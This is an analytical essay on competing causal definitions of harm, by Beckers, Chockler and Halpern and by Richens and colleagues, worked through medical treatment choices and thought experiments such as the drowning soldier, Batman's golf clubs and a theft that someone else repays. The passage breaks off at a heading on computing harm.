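Beckers and colleagues set the default utility *d* to 1, the utility of being cured, and compare each option with both of the others. Each death that an option causes then counts as 1 unit of harm.

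Under treatment 1, 20% of patients die. Treatment 2 would have saved 16% of all patients, so treatment 1 harmed them. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did, and Beckers and colleagues find no fact that, if held fixed, would let them survive. The expected harm of treatment 1 is therefore 0.16.

Treatment 2 also leaves 20% of patients dead. Here too, the other treatment would have saved 16% of all patients, namely the 10% who are robust and allergic and the 6% who are allergic but neither robust nor resistant. The remaining 4% would have died of the disease anyway, but treatment 2 killed them first. This is like Batman's heart attack: if we remove the treatment and hold fixed that the disease did not kill them, they live. Treatment 2 therefore harmed them as well, and its expected harm is 0.20.

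Beckers and colleagues give no figure for the harm of leaving patients untreated, but the same reasoning applies. Without treatment, 50% of patients die. At least one of the two treatments would have saved all but 4% of the patient population, so the harm is 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46.

| Option | Counterfactual harm (default: no treatment) | Beckers–Chockler–Halpern harm, no facts held fixed | Beckers–Chockler–Halpern harm |
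|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The two treatments tie in the middle column because expected harm ranks options by expected utility when no facts are held fixed and the default is 1. The difference between 0.16 and 0.20 comes entirely from the 4% of patients whom nobody could have saved.

That explanation of the doctors' preference seems wrong. A doctor who is uneasy about treatment 2 is presumably thinking of the 10% of patients who would have lived without treatment. Under the Beckers–Chockler–Halpern definition, those deaths are no worse than the deaths of patients whom treatment 1 fails to cure but treatment 2 would have cured.

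### The same outcomes by another mechanism

The figure of 0.16 depends on the details of the causal model, which Beckers and colleagues say they need not give. They tacitly assume that treatment 2 has no effect on the disease in allergic patients. The treatment could instead clear the disease in everyone but set off a fatal reaction in the 20% who are allergic, as an antibiotic might. The six kinds of patient, and each patient's outcome under every option, would be the same.

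The following calculation is not in their paper. Let *K* be 1 if a treatment kills the patient and 0 if not. Suppose a patient from the last group gets treatment 1 and dies of the disease. Treatment 1 did not kill this patient, so the actual value of *K* is 0, and we may hold *K* at 0 under the causal test.

| Change to the model | If treatment 2 clears the disease only in patients who are not allergic | If treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone |
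|---|---|---|
| None (treatment 1) | Dies of the disease | Dies of the disease |
| Switch to no treatment | Dies of the disease | Dies of the disease |
| Switch to treatment 2 | Dies of the reaction | Dies of the reaction |
| Switch to treatment 2, hold *K* at 0 | Dies of the disease | Lives |

With the new mechanism, treatment 1 rather than treatment 2 caused this 4% of patients to die rather than live, so treatment 1 harmed them too. Its expected harm rises from 0.16 to 0.20, and that of giving no treatment rises from 0.46 to 0.50 for the same reason. The expected harm of treatment 2 stays at 0.20 because it already included every death. The two treatments now have the same expected harm, so the definition no longer explains why a doctor would prefer the first.

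Condition H3 does not help, because it also holds when the alternative would have been equally bad. We could get 0.16 back by leaving *K* out of the model while keeping the matching variable for whether the disease kills the patient, but then we would need a reason to include that variable and not *K*.

A pharmacologist could find out whether treatment 2 clears the disease in the people it kills, but it is hard to see why the answer should affect whether treatment 1 harmed these patients, who took treatment 1. Counterfactual harm stays at 0 and 0.10 under both mechanisms because, unless we restrict it to chosen causal routes, it depends only on each patient's outcome under each option.

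### Does the default favour treating nobody?

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is to leave patients untreated, a doctor who does so harms no one. Leaving patients untreated would then be preferable to treatment 2, even though treatment 2 raises the survival rate from 50% to 80%. They think this conflicts with both intuition and medical practice.

The charge holds against someone who only wants to minimise harm. The decision rule in *Counterfactual harm* subtracts *λ* times the expected harm from the expected utility, which gives these scores:

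- no treatment: 0.5
- treatment 1: 0.8
- treatment 2: 0.8 − 0.1*λ*

Treatment 1 is better than no treatment for every value of *λ*. If only treatment 2 is available, it is better than no treatment whenever *λ* is below 3. At *λ* = 3, killing one patient counts as much as saving four.

But 3 may not be high enough to answer the objection. Richens and colleagues try *λ* = 10 and *λ* = 100 when they apply their rule to doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, and they say that a relatively large value is appropriate for medicine. With *λ* = 10, treatment 2 scores −0.2, so a rule meant to protect patients leaves them untreated, and 30 more in every hundred die.

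But Richens and colleagues also allow other defaults, such as treatment 1 where clinical guidelines require it. We can calculate the expected harms under each default from the six kinds of patient.

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

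With treatment 1 as the default, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.16*λ* and no treatment scores 0.5 − 0.3*λ*, so treatment 2 is better than no treatment for every *λ*. The objection therefore applies to one choice of default and a high *λ*.

### The comparison with placebo

Richens and colleagues, in turn, object to classing treatment 1 as harmful at all, as the rival result does, because no patient is worse off with it than without it. They note that medicine usually measures a drug's harms against a placebo or control group, for instance by the "number needed to harm", which is how many patients a doctor would have to treat for one more to suffer some bad outcome. Doctors would normally call treatment 1 less effective, rather than harmful, for patients in whom it works less well than treatment 2.

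The harm of 0.16 depends on which other treatments are available. If treatment 2 did not exist, the only alternative to treatment 1 would be no treatment, and the Beckers–Chockler–Halpern harm of treatment 1 would fall to 0. This dependence makes sense if we are judging the doctor's choice between the drugs, but less sense if we want to know whether treatment 1 is safe.

However, the practice of comparing drugs with placebos supports the choice of baseline but does not support counting the patients who would have lived without the drug. A trial compares death rates, and treatment 2's is 20% against 50% for the placebo, so the trial would find no excess deaths.

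Richens and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that calculating their measure from such rates requires a further assumption, namely that whether a patient dies under treatment is independent of whether they would have survived without it. For treatment 2, this assumption gives the correct harm, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. It also gives 0.10 for treatment 1, which has the same death rate, but the true figure is 0. Based on the death rates alone, the harm of either treatment could be anything from 0 to 0.20. We know that treatment 1 is harmless only because the example stipulates that it does nothing when it does not cure.

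### Combining a trial with patients' own choices

The debate about personalised medicine is over whether doctors should use such quantities. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) propose learning about individuals by combining a trial with data on patients who chose their own treatment. In their main example, 49% of patients in a trial recover with a drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women.

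The trial alone shows that the probability of benefit (recovering only with the drug) exceeds the probability of harm (recovering only without it) by 0.28. Only 21% recover without the drug, so the probability of harm is between 0 and 0.21, and the probability of benefit is between 0.28 and 0.49.

Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug, with different results.

| | Women | Men |
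|---|---|---|
| Take the drug and recover | 19% | 49% |
| Take the drug and die | 51% | 21% |
| Decline the drug and recover | 21% | 21% |
| Decline the drug and die | 9% | 9% |

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, explain how to use these data to work out how many people the drug would save and how many it would kill. The trial implies that 49% of men would recover if all of them took the drug. The men who choose it and recover make up 49% of all men, so no man who declines it would have recovered with it. Since 21% of men decline the drug and recover, it would have killed those 21%. By the same method, no man who takes the drug would have recovered without it, so it saves the 49% who take it and recover. Among women, the drug would kill none and save 28%. Nobody could have known from the trial alone that the drug would kill men but no women.

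Dawid and Senn accept the arithmetic but call the approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor does not know what a male patient would have chosen, and treats him only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm (*λ* = 2). The probability of benefit is 0.49 and three times the probability of harm is 0.63, so the doctor withholds the drug. If every doctor did this, 21% of men would recover instead of 49%, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

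The factor of three is their illustration. Beckers and colleagues note that Mueller and Pearl never state an explicit rule, and with a factor of two the men would get the drug. But any factor above about 2.3 produces the result Dawid and Senn describe, so their objection is serious for anyone who gives harm much extra weight.

A better policy for the men is to ask them what they want. If only those who want the drug take it, 70% recover, more than if all or none of them are treated. Dawid and Senn agree that a doctor who knows what a man would choose should follow his choice. (Only 40% of women recover when they choose for themselves, compared with 49% when all take the drug, so doctors should recommend it to every woman.) The extra data are valuable here because they identify a group of men who should not take the drug, and a doctor can use this without giving harm any special weight.

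### Two meanings of "do no harm"

*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) distinguishes two ideas of harm. A treatment does counterfactual harm to a patient who would have done better without it. It does interventionist harm if patients with the same relevant known features do worse on average with it than without it. A trial can measure interventionist harm but not counterfactual harm.

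They argue that medical ethics fits the second idea better. A doctor meets the standard of due care by giving a treatment that trials have found no worse than the alternative, even if some patients would have done better on the other one. They also warn that policies designed to avoid counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths, although they say they are not promoting either approach.

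The warning does not apply to the choice between treatments 1 and 2. Both have the same survival rate, so a doctor can prefer treatment 1 without losing more lives. More lives are lost only when concern about harm overrides a difference in survival, as it does for the men in Mueller and Pearl's example.

Mueller and Pearl replied that counterfactual reasoning is vital, since the average effect of the drug on men does not show the harm it does. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answered that this comparison is unfair because it uses the data on patients' choices in the counterfactual analysis but not in the analysis of average effects. If we use those data in both, we find that the drug lowers the average death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would choose it and raises it by 70 points among men who would not.

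They then prove that the two approaches always agree on whether the data establish any harm. With trial data alone, we can be sure that a treatment does some counterfactual harm if and only if it raises the average death rate. With data on patients' choices as well, we can be sure of this if and only if the treatment raises the death rate among those who would choose it or among those who would not.

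This theorem concerns what such data can prove, and does not make the two approaches equivalent. A trial of treatment 2 would show a lower death rate than no treatment, so it would not reveal harm under either approach, although the treatment kills 10% of patients who would otherwise have lived. An allergy test would reveal the problem under both. Without such a test, only the counterfactual approach gives a doctor a reason to prefer treatment 1, and applying it requires knowing how the treatments work as well as having trial data.

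### When bounds are enough

Exact figures like those for the men are very rare. Dawid and Senn prove that they are available only if, in each group, at least one of the two options has a certain outcome. In the example, men who decline the drug would be certain to die if they took it. Dawid and Senn also doubt that patients in a trial are similar enough to patients outside it to justify combining the data this way. In TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs, some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others with ibuprofen. The protocols were nearly identical, but the patients at the two sets of centres differed in important ways from the start, and even those taking lumiracoxib had different results.

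The first of these problems may matter less than it seems, because a doctor does not always need an exact figure. Dawid and Senn give an example with the same trial results in which the harm is between 0 and 0.12. Watson and Beckers point out that with *λ* = 2, the rule recommends treatment whenever the harm is below 0.28 / 2 = 0.14. Since the harm is at most 0.12, the doctor should treat under this rule.

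In Watson and Beckers's own example, the upper bound is 0.16, which leaves the decision open. If we can assume that the treatment does not lower any patient's chance of recovery, the bound falls to 0.115 and the doctor should treat. This is weaker than assuming that the treatment never harms anyone, because Watson and Beckers allow outcomes to remain a matter of chance even when we know everything about the patient.

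In their models, the rule can forbid a treatment that improves every patient's chances. Suppose that a treatment raises each patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 60%, and that the outcome with the treatment is independent of the outcome without it. The probability of harm is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the probability of benefit is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. With *λ* = 2, the rule forbids the treatment, just as it can require the Russian roulette player to keep the deadlier gun. Watson and Beckers accept that a *λ* chosen for deterministic models is too demanding here, and suggest lowering it. But it is doubtful that this kind of bad luck should count as harm by the treatment.

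### Where the definition of harm fits in

Beckers and colleagues see this debate as a simpler version of their dispute with Richens and colleagues. Mueller and Pearl in effect treat non-treatment as the default action and use the but-for test, so the objections to Richens and colleagues' definition also apply to them. Beckers and colleagues think that Dawid and Senn's rule has the same limitations as maximising expected utility. They add that the debate has considered only individual patients, while health policy usually concerns groups.

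Beckers, Chockler and Halpern do not say what their own definition implies for treating the men, but we can work it out. With recovery as the default and no facts held fixed, giving a man the drug does 0.21 of expected harm and withholding it does 0.49. Someone who minimises harm should therefore give him the drug, as Dawid and Senn recommend. For a choice between treatment and no treatment, taking recovery as the default removes the special concern about harming patients that Mueller and Pearl wanted to capture.

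Holding facts fixed can change the answer, but neither side would welcome the result. Another 30% of men die with or without the drug. Suppose the drug has no effect on these men's disease but kills them just before the disease would have. By the reasoning that gave treatment 2 its extra 0.04, the drug harms them too, so its expected harm is 0.51, while the expected harm of withholding it is still 0.49. A doctor who minimised expected harm would then withhold the drug from all the men, and 21% would recover instead of 49%.

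## Five cases on which the two definitions disagree

Both definitions can explain why a doctor might prefer treatment 1 to treatment 2. They disagree more sharply in five other cases, where the question is whether a particular person did any harm. Richens and colleagues give four of these cases, three of them as counterexamples to the Beckers–Chockler–Halpern definition. Beckers and colleagues give the other, about a drug, as a counterexample to the rival definition.

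### The drowning soldier

A soldier is drowning in a river. His officer, who has a responsibility to help him if he can, is standing on the bank. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. Sharpshooter 1 will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and sharpshooter 2 will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and sharpshooter 2 kills the soldier.

Let *R* be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be 1 if the corresponding sharpshooter fires, and let *D* be 1 if the soldier dies. The equations for the sharpshooters are *S*₁ = *R* and *S*₂ = not-*R*. The soldier lives (*D* = 0) only if the officer attempts a rescue and neither sharpshooter fires. The soldier's utility is 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies, and we can set the default utility *d* at 1.

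| Change to the model | *S*₁ | *S*₂ | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *R* ← 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *R* ← 1, *S*₁ ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

H1 holds because 0 is less than 1. H2 holds because the soldier lives if the officer attempts a rescue and we hold fixed that sharpshooter 1 did not fire. So the officer harmed the soldier by staying on the bank, and the amount of harm is 1.

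On the rival definition, the total harm is 0 whichever action is the default, since the soldier dies either way. The direct harm is also 0, because if both sharpshooters act as they actually did, sharpshooter 2 kills the soldier during the rescue. The harm is 1 only if we leave out the route through sharpshooter 1 and keep the one through sharpshooter 2, a comparison that Richens and colleagues say nobody is interested in. They conclude that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

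This objection is strong because the officer could not have saved the soldier. Lowering the default does not answer it. If *d* is 0, H1 fails for the officer, but it also fails for whoever shot the soldier.

Richens and colleagues say that sharpshooter 2 clearly harmed the soldier. That is surely right, but their equations don't imply it under either definition. If the officer stays on the bank, *D* is 1 whatever sharpshooter 2 does, because the soldier drowns. We can fix the model by adding a variable for the soldier drowning, which is 1 if nobody rescues or shoots him. If we remove the shot and hold this variable at its actual value of 0, the soldier lives, so the shot harmed him. The objection still applies, because the officer's inaction counts as a harm in the larger model too.

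The original equations also have an odd implication for the officer's choice. Suppose the officer attempts the rescue and sharpshooter 1 kills the soldier. If we switch *R* to 0, the soldier drowns whatever we hold fixed, so the attempt did no harm. An officer who minimised harm to the soldier would therefore attempt a rescue that could not succeed. In the larger model, both options do 1 unit of harm.

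### The officer's order

Beckers and colleagues respond with a simpler case of the same kind. Two soldiers are waiting for an officer to decide whether they should shoot a potential enemy. One soldier is a spy who will do the opposite of what the officer orders, so one of them will kill the man in any case.

Let *X* be 1 if the officer orders them to shoot, *L* be 1 if the loyal soldier shoots, *T* be 1 if the spy shoots, and *D* be 1 if the man dies. Then *L* = *X*, *T* = not-*X*, and *D* = *L* or *T*.

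| What the officer did | Change to the model | *L* | *T* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the order | None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gave the order | *X* ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gave the order | *X* ← 0, *T* ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gave no order | None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gave no order | *X* ← 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gave no order | *X* ← 1, *L* ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The officer causes the death whatever he does. Beckers and colleagues find this unproblematic if he gave the order and far less plausible if he did not. But the two halves of the table are symmetric, so a test that uses only the equations has to treat them alike. In *Counterfactual dependency and actual causation in CP-logic and structural models*, Beckers and Vennekens had already listed such "switching" cases among the difficulties for Halpern and Pearl's approach to causation.

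Beckers and colleagues say we could appeal to the normative difference between ordering a shooting and not ordering one. They set the issue aside because it concerns causation in general rather than harm specifically.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern are right about where the problem comes from, but their definition of harm still has it. The rival definition, from Richens and colleagues, avoids it only partly. Under that definition, the total harm is 0 whether or not the officer gives the order, since one of the soldiers shoots the man either way. This clears the officer who gives no order, but the modeller can find the order harmful only by leaving out the route through the spy. Richens and colleagues allow this, but the judgement about orders then comes from the modeller rather than the definition.

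Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking by normality could distinguish the two halves of the table. The witness for the order is a situation in which the officer gives no order and nobody shoots, which is more normal than what happened. In the witness for the absence of an order, the officer orders a killing and the loyal soldier disobeys, which we could reasonably call less normal.

Under the same ranking, the officer on the riverbank still counts as harming the soldier. The witness there is a situation in which he attempts a rescue, as is his responsibility, and nobody fires. By ordinary moral norms, this is more normal than what happened. If we excluded it because sharpshooter 1 would certainly have fired, we should also exclude the situation in which Batman survives a flaming cannonball, and his heart attack would no longer count as harming him. So the drowning soldier is a harder case than the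 one Beckers and colleagues offer in its place.

### Is strict harm the same as counterfactual harm?

*Counterfactual harm* claims that strict harm is essentially the largest total harm over all possible default actions, cut off at the default utility. If that were true, strict harm would give the right verdict on the drowning soldier, as it did for the car and the safety fence, because the total harm is 0 for both of the officer's possible defaults.

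But H3 also holds for ties. The soldier would have died during a rescue attempt too, so staying on the bank was a strict harm of 1.

The claimed reduction therefore fails in ties like this one, where the alternative would have been equally bad but passes the causal test when some variable is held fixed. Ruling out ties would clear the officer, but Batman's heart attack would then no longer be a strict harm.

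The two definitions can also agree that there was harm but disagree about how much. Suppose sharpshooter 1 is a poor shot who would only have wounded the soldier, leaving him with a utility of 0.5. A rescue attempt would then have been worthwhile. If rescue is the default action, the counterfactual harm of staying on the bank is 0.5. The strict harm is 1, because we may still hold fixed that sharpshooter 1 did not fire and compare the soldier's death with a rescue that leaves him uninjured. The counterfactual figure is clearly better here, since the officer could not have brought the soldier back unhurt.

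*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* also simplifies the causal definition in a way that removes this difference. It cites the Beckers–Chockler–Halpern definition as its example of a causal account of harm, but its own formula is based on how another decision would have turned out, given that a baseline decision had a harmless outcome. The soldier dies whatever the officer decides, so there is no harm under this formula, though there is under the original definition.

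### Golf clubs and a robbery

Although the soldier's case depends on holding a fact fixed, the but-for test is enough to establish causation in the case where Batman keeps his golf clubs and Eve then robs the unarmed Robin. Batman had no obligation to give Robin the clubs and knew nothing about Eve.

Let *G* be 1 if Batman gives Robin the clubs, and let *E* be 1 if Eve robs him, so that *E* = not-*G*. The outcome covers both whether Robin has clubs and whether Eve has robbed him. Richens and colleagues only rank the outcomes, but we can give them numbers:

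- no clubs, and Eve robs him: 0.2
- no clubs, and no robbery: 0.5
- clubs, and no robbery: 0.6

Beckers and colleagues agree that the natural default is that Robin has no clubs and is not robbed, so *d* = 0.5. His actual utility is 0.2, so H1 holds. If we set *G* to 1, his utility is 0.6, so H2 holds without freezing any variables, and so does H3. Batman therefore strictly harmed Robin, by min(0.5, 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.3. The harm Eve caused Robin is also 0.3, because his utility would have been 0.5 if she had left him alone.

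On the rival definition, the default is that Batman keeps his own clubs. He kept them, so the harm he caused is 0. Eve's default is not to rob anyone, so the harm she caused is 0.3.

Beckers and colleagues defend their verdict by comparing the case with the ordinary one, in which Batman keeps the clubs and nobody robs Robin. The default utility is the same in both cases, but Robin falls below it only when he is robbed. Batman's obligations are also the same, so a definition that bases the default action on obligations implies that Batman merely failed to benefit Robin in both cases.

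The numbers give this reply some support. Robin ended up 0.4 worse off than he would have been with the clubs. With a default utility, 0.3 of this difference counts as harm (the loss from the robbery) and 0.1 as missed benefit (the value of the clubs). A default action doesn't allow this division. If we decided that Batman should have handed over the clubs, perhaps because he knew about Eve, the counterfactual harm he caused would be the full 0.4.

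But the reply leads to some strange totals. Suppose that 20 golfers pass Robin before the robbery, and that a club from any one of them would have deterred Eve. Each golfer's omission is a but-for cause of the robbery, so each golfer did 0.3 of harm. Together the golfers did 6 units of harm and Eve did another 0.3, although Robin lost only 0.3. The total therefore doesn't measure how bad the robbery was for Robin, and Eve is just one of 21 people who count as having harmed him.

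### A theft that someone else makes good

Bob starts with $1, Alice steals $*K* from him, Eve replaces the money by giving him $*E*, and he ends up with $*Y*. The equations are *E* = *K* and *Y* = 1 − *K* + *E*, and Bob's utility is *Y*. Suppose Alice steals $10.

| Change to the model | *E* | *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| None (*K* = 10) | 10 | 1 |
| *K* ← 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *K* ← 0, *E* ← 10 | 10 | 11 |

H2 holds, because Bob would have had $11 if Alice had stolen nothing and Eve had still given him $10. H3 holds because of a tie. The result therefore depends on H1 and the default. If *d* is at least 1, the harm is min(*d*, 11) − 1, which gives the following amounts.

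| Default utility *d* | Harm of the theft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 11 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 |

A harm of $10 requires a default of at least $11, and a harm of *K* dollars requires a default of at least 1 + *K*. Richens and colleagues object that the default would then depend on how much Alice chose to steal.

Their own definition gives a total harm of 0, since Bob would have had $1 anyway. They get the answer they want from the direct harm, which leaves out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve's gift. If Eve had made the gift without the theft, Bob would have had $11, so the direct harm is 10. They think one person's good deed should not by default cancel another person's harm, because we may want to punish Alice in proportion to the harm and reward Eve in proportion to the benefit. With no gift as the default, Eve's benefit is also 10. On Beckers and colleagues' definition of benefit,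 if both ends of the default interval are at $1, Eve did not benefit Bob, because she only brought him back to his default.

Beckers and colleagues' reply that calling the theft harmful confuses harm with blame is doubtful. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) sets out to judge whether someone suffers harm independently of whether anyone acts immorally. He imagines breaking an unconscious person's arm and then returning it to its original state, and says that the first act harms the person and the second benefits them. Natural events raise the same problem. Nobody blames a hailstorm for ruining a farmer's crop, but it seems to harm the farmer even if a generous neighbour later pays for the crop.

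Beckers and colleagues could accept this without raising the default, by measuring the outcome just after the theft, when Bob has 1 − *K*. If *K* is 10 and the default is still $1, his utility is −9. It would have been 1 without the theft, so the harm is 10. For any *K*, the harm is *K*. This fits what is surely the natural description, that Bob suffered a harm that Eve later made good. But the modeller then has to decide when to measure the outcome, and the definition gives no rule for that.

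### A standard drug and a rare reaction

The next case is an objection to default actions. A doctor prescribes a standard and very reliable drug. The patient has a very rare allergic reaction, which is far worse than the original condition. Let *T* be 1 if the doctor prescribes the drug, and let *A* be 1 if the patient is allergic. We can use these utilities:

- no drug: 0.7
- drug, not allergic: 1
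- drug, allergic: 0.1

In the actual context, *T* = 1 and *A* = 1. With good health as the default, *d* = 1 and H1 holds. Setting *T* to 0 raises the patient's utility from 0.1 to 0.7, so H2 and H3 hold too. The drug strictly harmed the patient, and the amount of harm is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

Richens and colleagues mention clinical guidelines as a possible source of default actions. If the guidelines recommend the drug, prescribing it is the default and the counterfactual harm is 0. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, so they reject this result.

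Each side has revised its position slightly in response to the other. Beckers and colleagues first objected to the rival definition on the grounds that doing what is "morally preferable" can cause harm. Richens and colleagues answered that their definition allows for this. If treatment 2 from their example is the only one available, giving it may be morally preferable to doing nothing, but it still has an expected harm of 0.10. The 2024 version of the objection instead concerns a "perfectly reasonable default action".

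Richens and colleagues also discuss a doctor who follows the guidelines by giving treatment 2 to a patient who then dies of an allergic reaction. Asking whether receiving the treatment harmed the patient suggests a comparison with no treatment, whatever the doctor was supposed to do, although Richens and colleagues say we may be tempted to make treatment 2 the default. In the drug case, comparing with no treatment gives a harm of 0.6, which matches the Beckers–Chockler–Halpern figure.

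So the rival definition can give the right answer here, but only once someone has decided what the question means.

A fairly simple rule for choosing the default, which neither group proposes, is to compare what the agent did with doing nothing and with what the agent was required to do, and use the larger amount of harm. The table applies this rule to four cases from *Counterfactual harm*, using the earlier proportions of robust, resistant and allergic patients. The patient died in each case, so the amount of harm is the probability that this patient would have lived under the default.

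| What happened | Harm compared with doing nothing | Harm compared with the required action | Larger amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor gives treatment 1, as required | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A doctor required to give treatment 1 does nothing | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A doctor gives treatment 2, as required | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A bystander with no duty of care does nothing | 0 | No required action | 0 |

The last column matches the verdict of Richens and colleagues in every row. Under the rule, Batman also does not harm Robin, and the neighbour who forgot a promise to water the plants is distinguished from the stranger who walked past them. To apply the rule, we need to know people's duties, and it does not specify which causal routes to include.

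### The thief and the mercy killer

The choice of routes matters most in the story where Alice steals $1 from Bob before Eve can steal $2, and in the one where Alice shoots Bob painlessly before Eve can torture him to death.

Let *E* be 1 if Eve is present, *A* be 1 if Alice acts, *P* be 1 if Alice's theft or shot succeeds, and *Q* be 1 if Eve carries out her plan. In both stories, the equations are *A* = *E*, *P* = *A*, and *Q* = *E* ∧ ¬*P*. Bob's utility is 1 if Alice succeeds, 0 if Eve does, and 2 if neither does.

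| Change to the model | *P* | *Q* | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *A* ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *A* ← 0, *Q* ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With a default utility of 2, H1 and H2 hold but H3 fails, because Bob would have been worse off if Alice had done nothing. So in both stories Alice harmed him by 1 unit but did not strictly harm him. The case of the self-driving car that hits the safety fence has the same equations, with the stationary car in place of Eve and the fence in place of Alice's act. Beckers and colleagues' definition therefore treats the car, the thief and the mercy killer alike if we set the default at the best outcome in each case.

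Richens and colleagues use the third row for the theft, which gives a direct harm of 1, and the second row for the shooting, which gives a total harm of 0. They add that psychologists have found people attribute harm more readily to its direct cause than to someone who causes it as a side effect.

The two definitions have more in common here than Beckers, Richens and their colleagues suggest. Each offers one notion of harm on which Alice harmed Bob and another on which she did not. Beckers and colleagues call these harm and strict harm and apply both to each story, while Richens and colleagues choose one for each story. Richens and colleagues also accept that the shooting was directly harmful and that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no unambiguous answer.

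They choose the total harm for the shooting, calling it the "morally relevant harm", because Alice fired to stop Eve. Suppose instead that Alice hates Bob, knows nothing about Eve and shoots him at the same moment with the same result. The equation *A* = *E* would have to change, since she would have fired with or without Eve, but what happens to Bob after the shot would be the same. By their reasoning, we should now use the direct harm, so this Alice harmed Bob by 1 unit, whereas the merciful Alice did not harm him at all.

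That looks more like a difference in what we think of Alice than in what happened to Bob. Beckers and colleagues cite this case as one where Richens and colleagues use moral intuitions to defend a judgement about harm, and the criticism seems fair here.

### Defaults on outcomes and defaults on actions

A default utility describes how well off the victim should be, while a default action describes what a particular agent should have done. This difference explains most of the disagreement over Batman's golf clubs, and combining two of the medical cases makes it clearer.

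Suppose a doctor and a bystander are with a patient who will die without treatment. Either could give treatment 1, which would save the patient with a probability of 0.6. Only the doctor has a duty to give it. Neither gives it, and the patient dies.

| | Doctor | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Beckers–Chockler–Halpern harm, *d* = 1 (alive) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Beckers–Chockler–Halpern harm, *d* = 0 (dead) | 0 | 0 |
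| Counterfactual harm, each with their own default action | 0.6 | 0 |

The same default utility has to apply to both the doctor and the bystander, as it does to the neighbour and the stranger who both let the plants die. With default actions, we can require the doctor to provide treatment and require nothing of the bystander.

Default actions have the opposite limitation. Batman's default is the same whether or not Eve is waiting, so he counts as doing no harm in either case, however badly Robin fares. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a mistake, but we should expect it if we judge Batman by what he owed Robin.

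Joseph Raz's account of harm contains both ideas. *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, by Tahzib, quotes a passage in which Raz argues that we can harm people without making them worse off than before. He says that we do so by failing in a duty to them, and also that an omission can harm people by leaving them worse off than they should then be. The first formulation suggests a default action and the second a default utility. They agree when only one person could have helped and that person had a duty to do so. They disagree about the doctor and the bystander, because both omissions left the patient worse off than he should have been but only the doctor failed in a duty.

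Beckers and colleagues could separate the two by letting *d* depend on whose action we are judging. For Batman's choice, we could set Robin's default at 0.2, the utility Robin would have if Batman did everything he owed him. H1 then fails, so Batman did no harm. For Eve's choice, the default would still be 0.5, so Eve did harm. The default would still not depend on what Batman or Eve actually did, so this change would avoid the dependence that Richens and colleagues objected to in the theft case. But *d* would then just be the utility of each agent's default action, and Beckers and colleagues would have to decide what that action is, which is already a problem for the rival definition.

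### Harm and blame

Beckers and colleagues would probably not want this change, because they do not think a definition of harm should identify who failed in a duty. They treat harm caused by people as morally neutral, like harm caused by forest fires, and argue that we would otherwise need two analyses of harm. They add that people are usually blameworthy for an outcome only if it is a harm, and they hope to combine harm and blame in a fuller theory of moral responsibility.

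Richens and colleagues can also apply their formula to natural events by treating them as if they were actions. Beckers and colleagues reply that it is harder to choose a default for an event. This difficulty seems minor, because the default can often be no fire or a normal amount of rain. But it does show that the default in the golf-club case depends on obligations, which fires and rain do not have.

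The philosophical literature gives some support to the neutral view. Bradley requires that a theory of harm not presuppose that harming is morally wrong, and Rabenberg accepts this requirement. In one of Rabenberg's examples, a billionaire loses $1,000, either by accident or to a thief. Rabenberg says that the billionaire suffers harm either way but is wronged only if the money is stolen.

However, Beckers and colleagues' own definition also depends on norms. They give Robin a higher default when he is Batman's regular caddy, and a neutral observer would need a view about what people may expect from one another to choose between the two defaults. The two definitions differ over whether the norms apply to what the victim has or to what the agent does.

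Bradley also proposes that harm should be something that moral restrictions could sensibly forbid. Beckers and colleagues' definition does less well by this standard, because a rule against harming people would then forbid Batman to keep his own golf clubs whenever a thief was nearby, and forbid the officer on the riverbank to stay where he was. Beckers and colleagues can say that such harms are blameless, but then the rule needs a list of exceptions, which the definition does not supply.

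We could try to satisfy both sides with Klocksiem's distinction between there being harm and someone having done harm. On this view, Robin suffered a harm, and Batman's decision was among its causes, but only Eve did harm. Rabenberg would consider this a serious drawback, since he finds it very plausible that to harm people is just to cause them to suffer harm. The Beckers–Chockler–Halpern definition is based on that idea, and the case of the officer on the riverbank is the best reason to doubt it.

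## Computing harm and using the definition

The examples so far have only a few variables, so we could find the right facts to hold fixed by looking at the equations. A hospital or a car manufacturer with a larger model would need a computer. In an appendix to their paper on amounts of harm, Beckers and colleagues work out how hard this computation is.

### What a computer has to search

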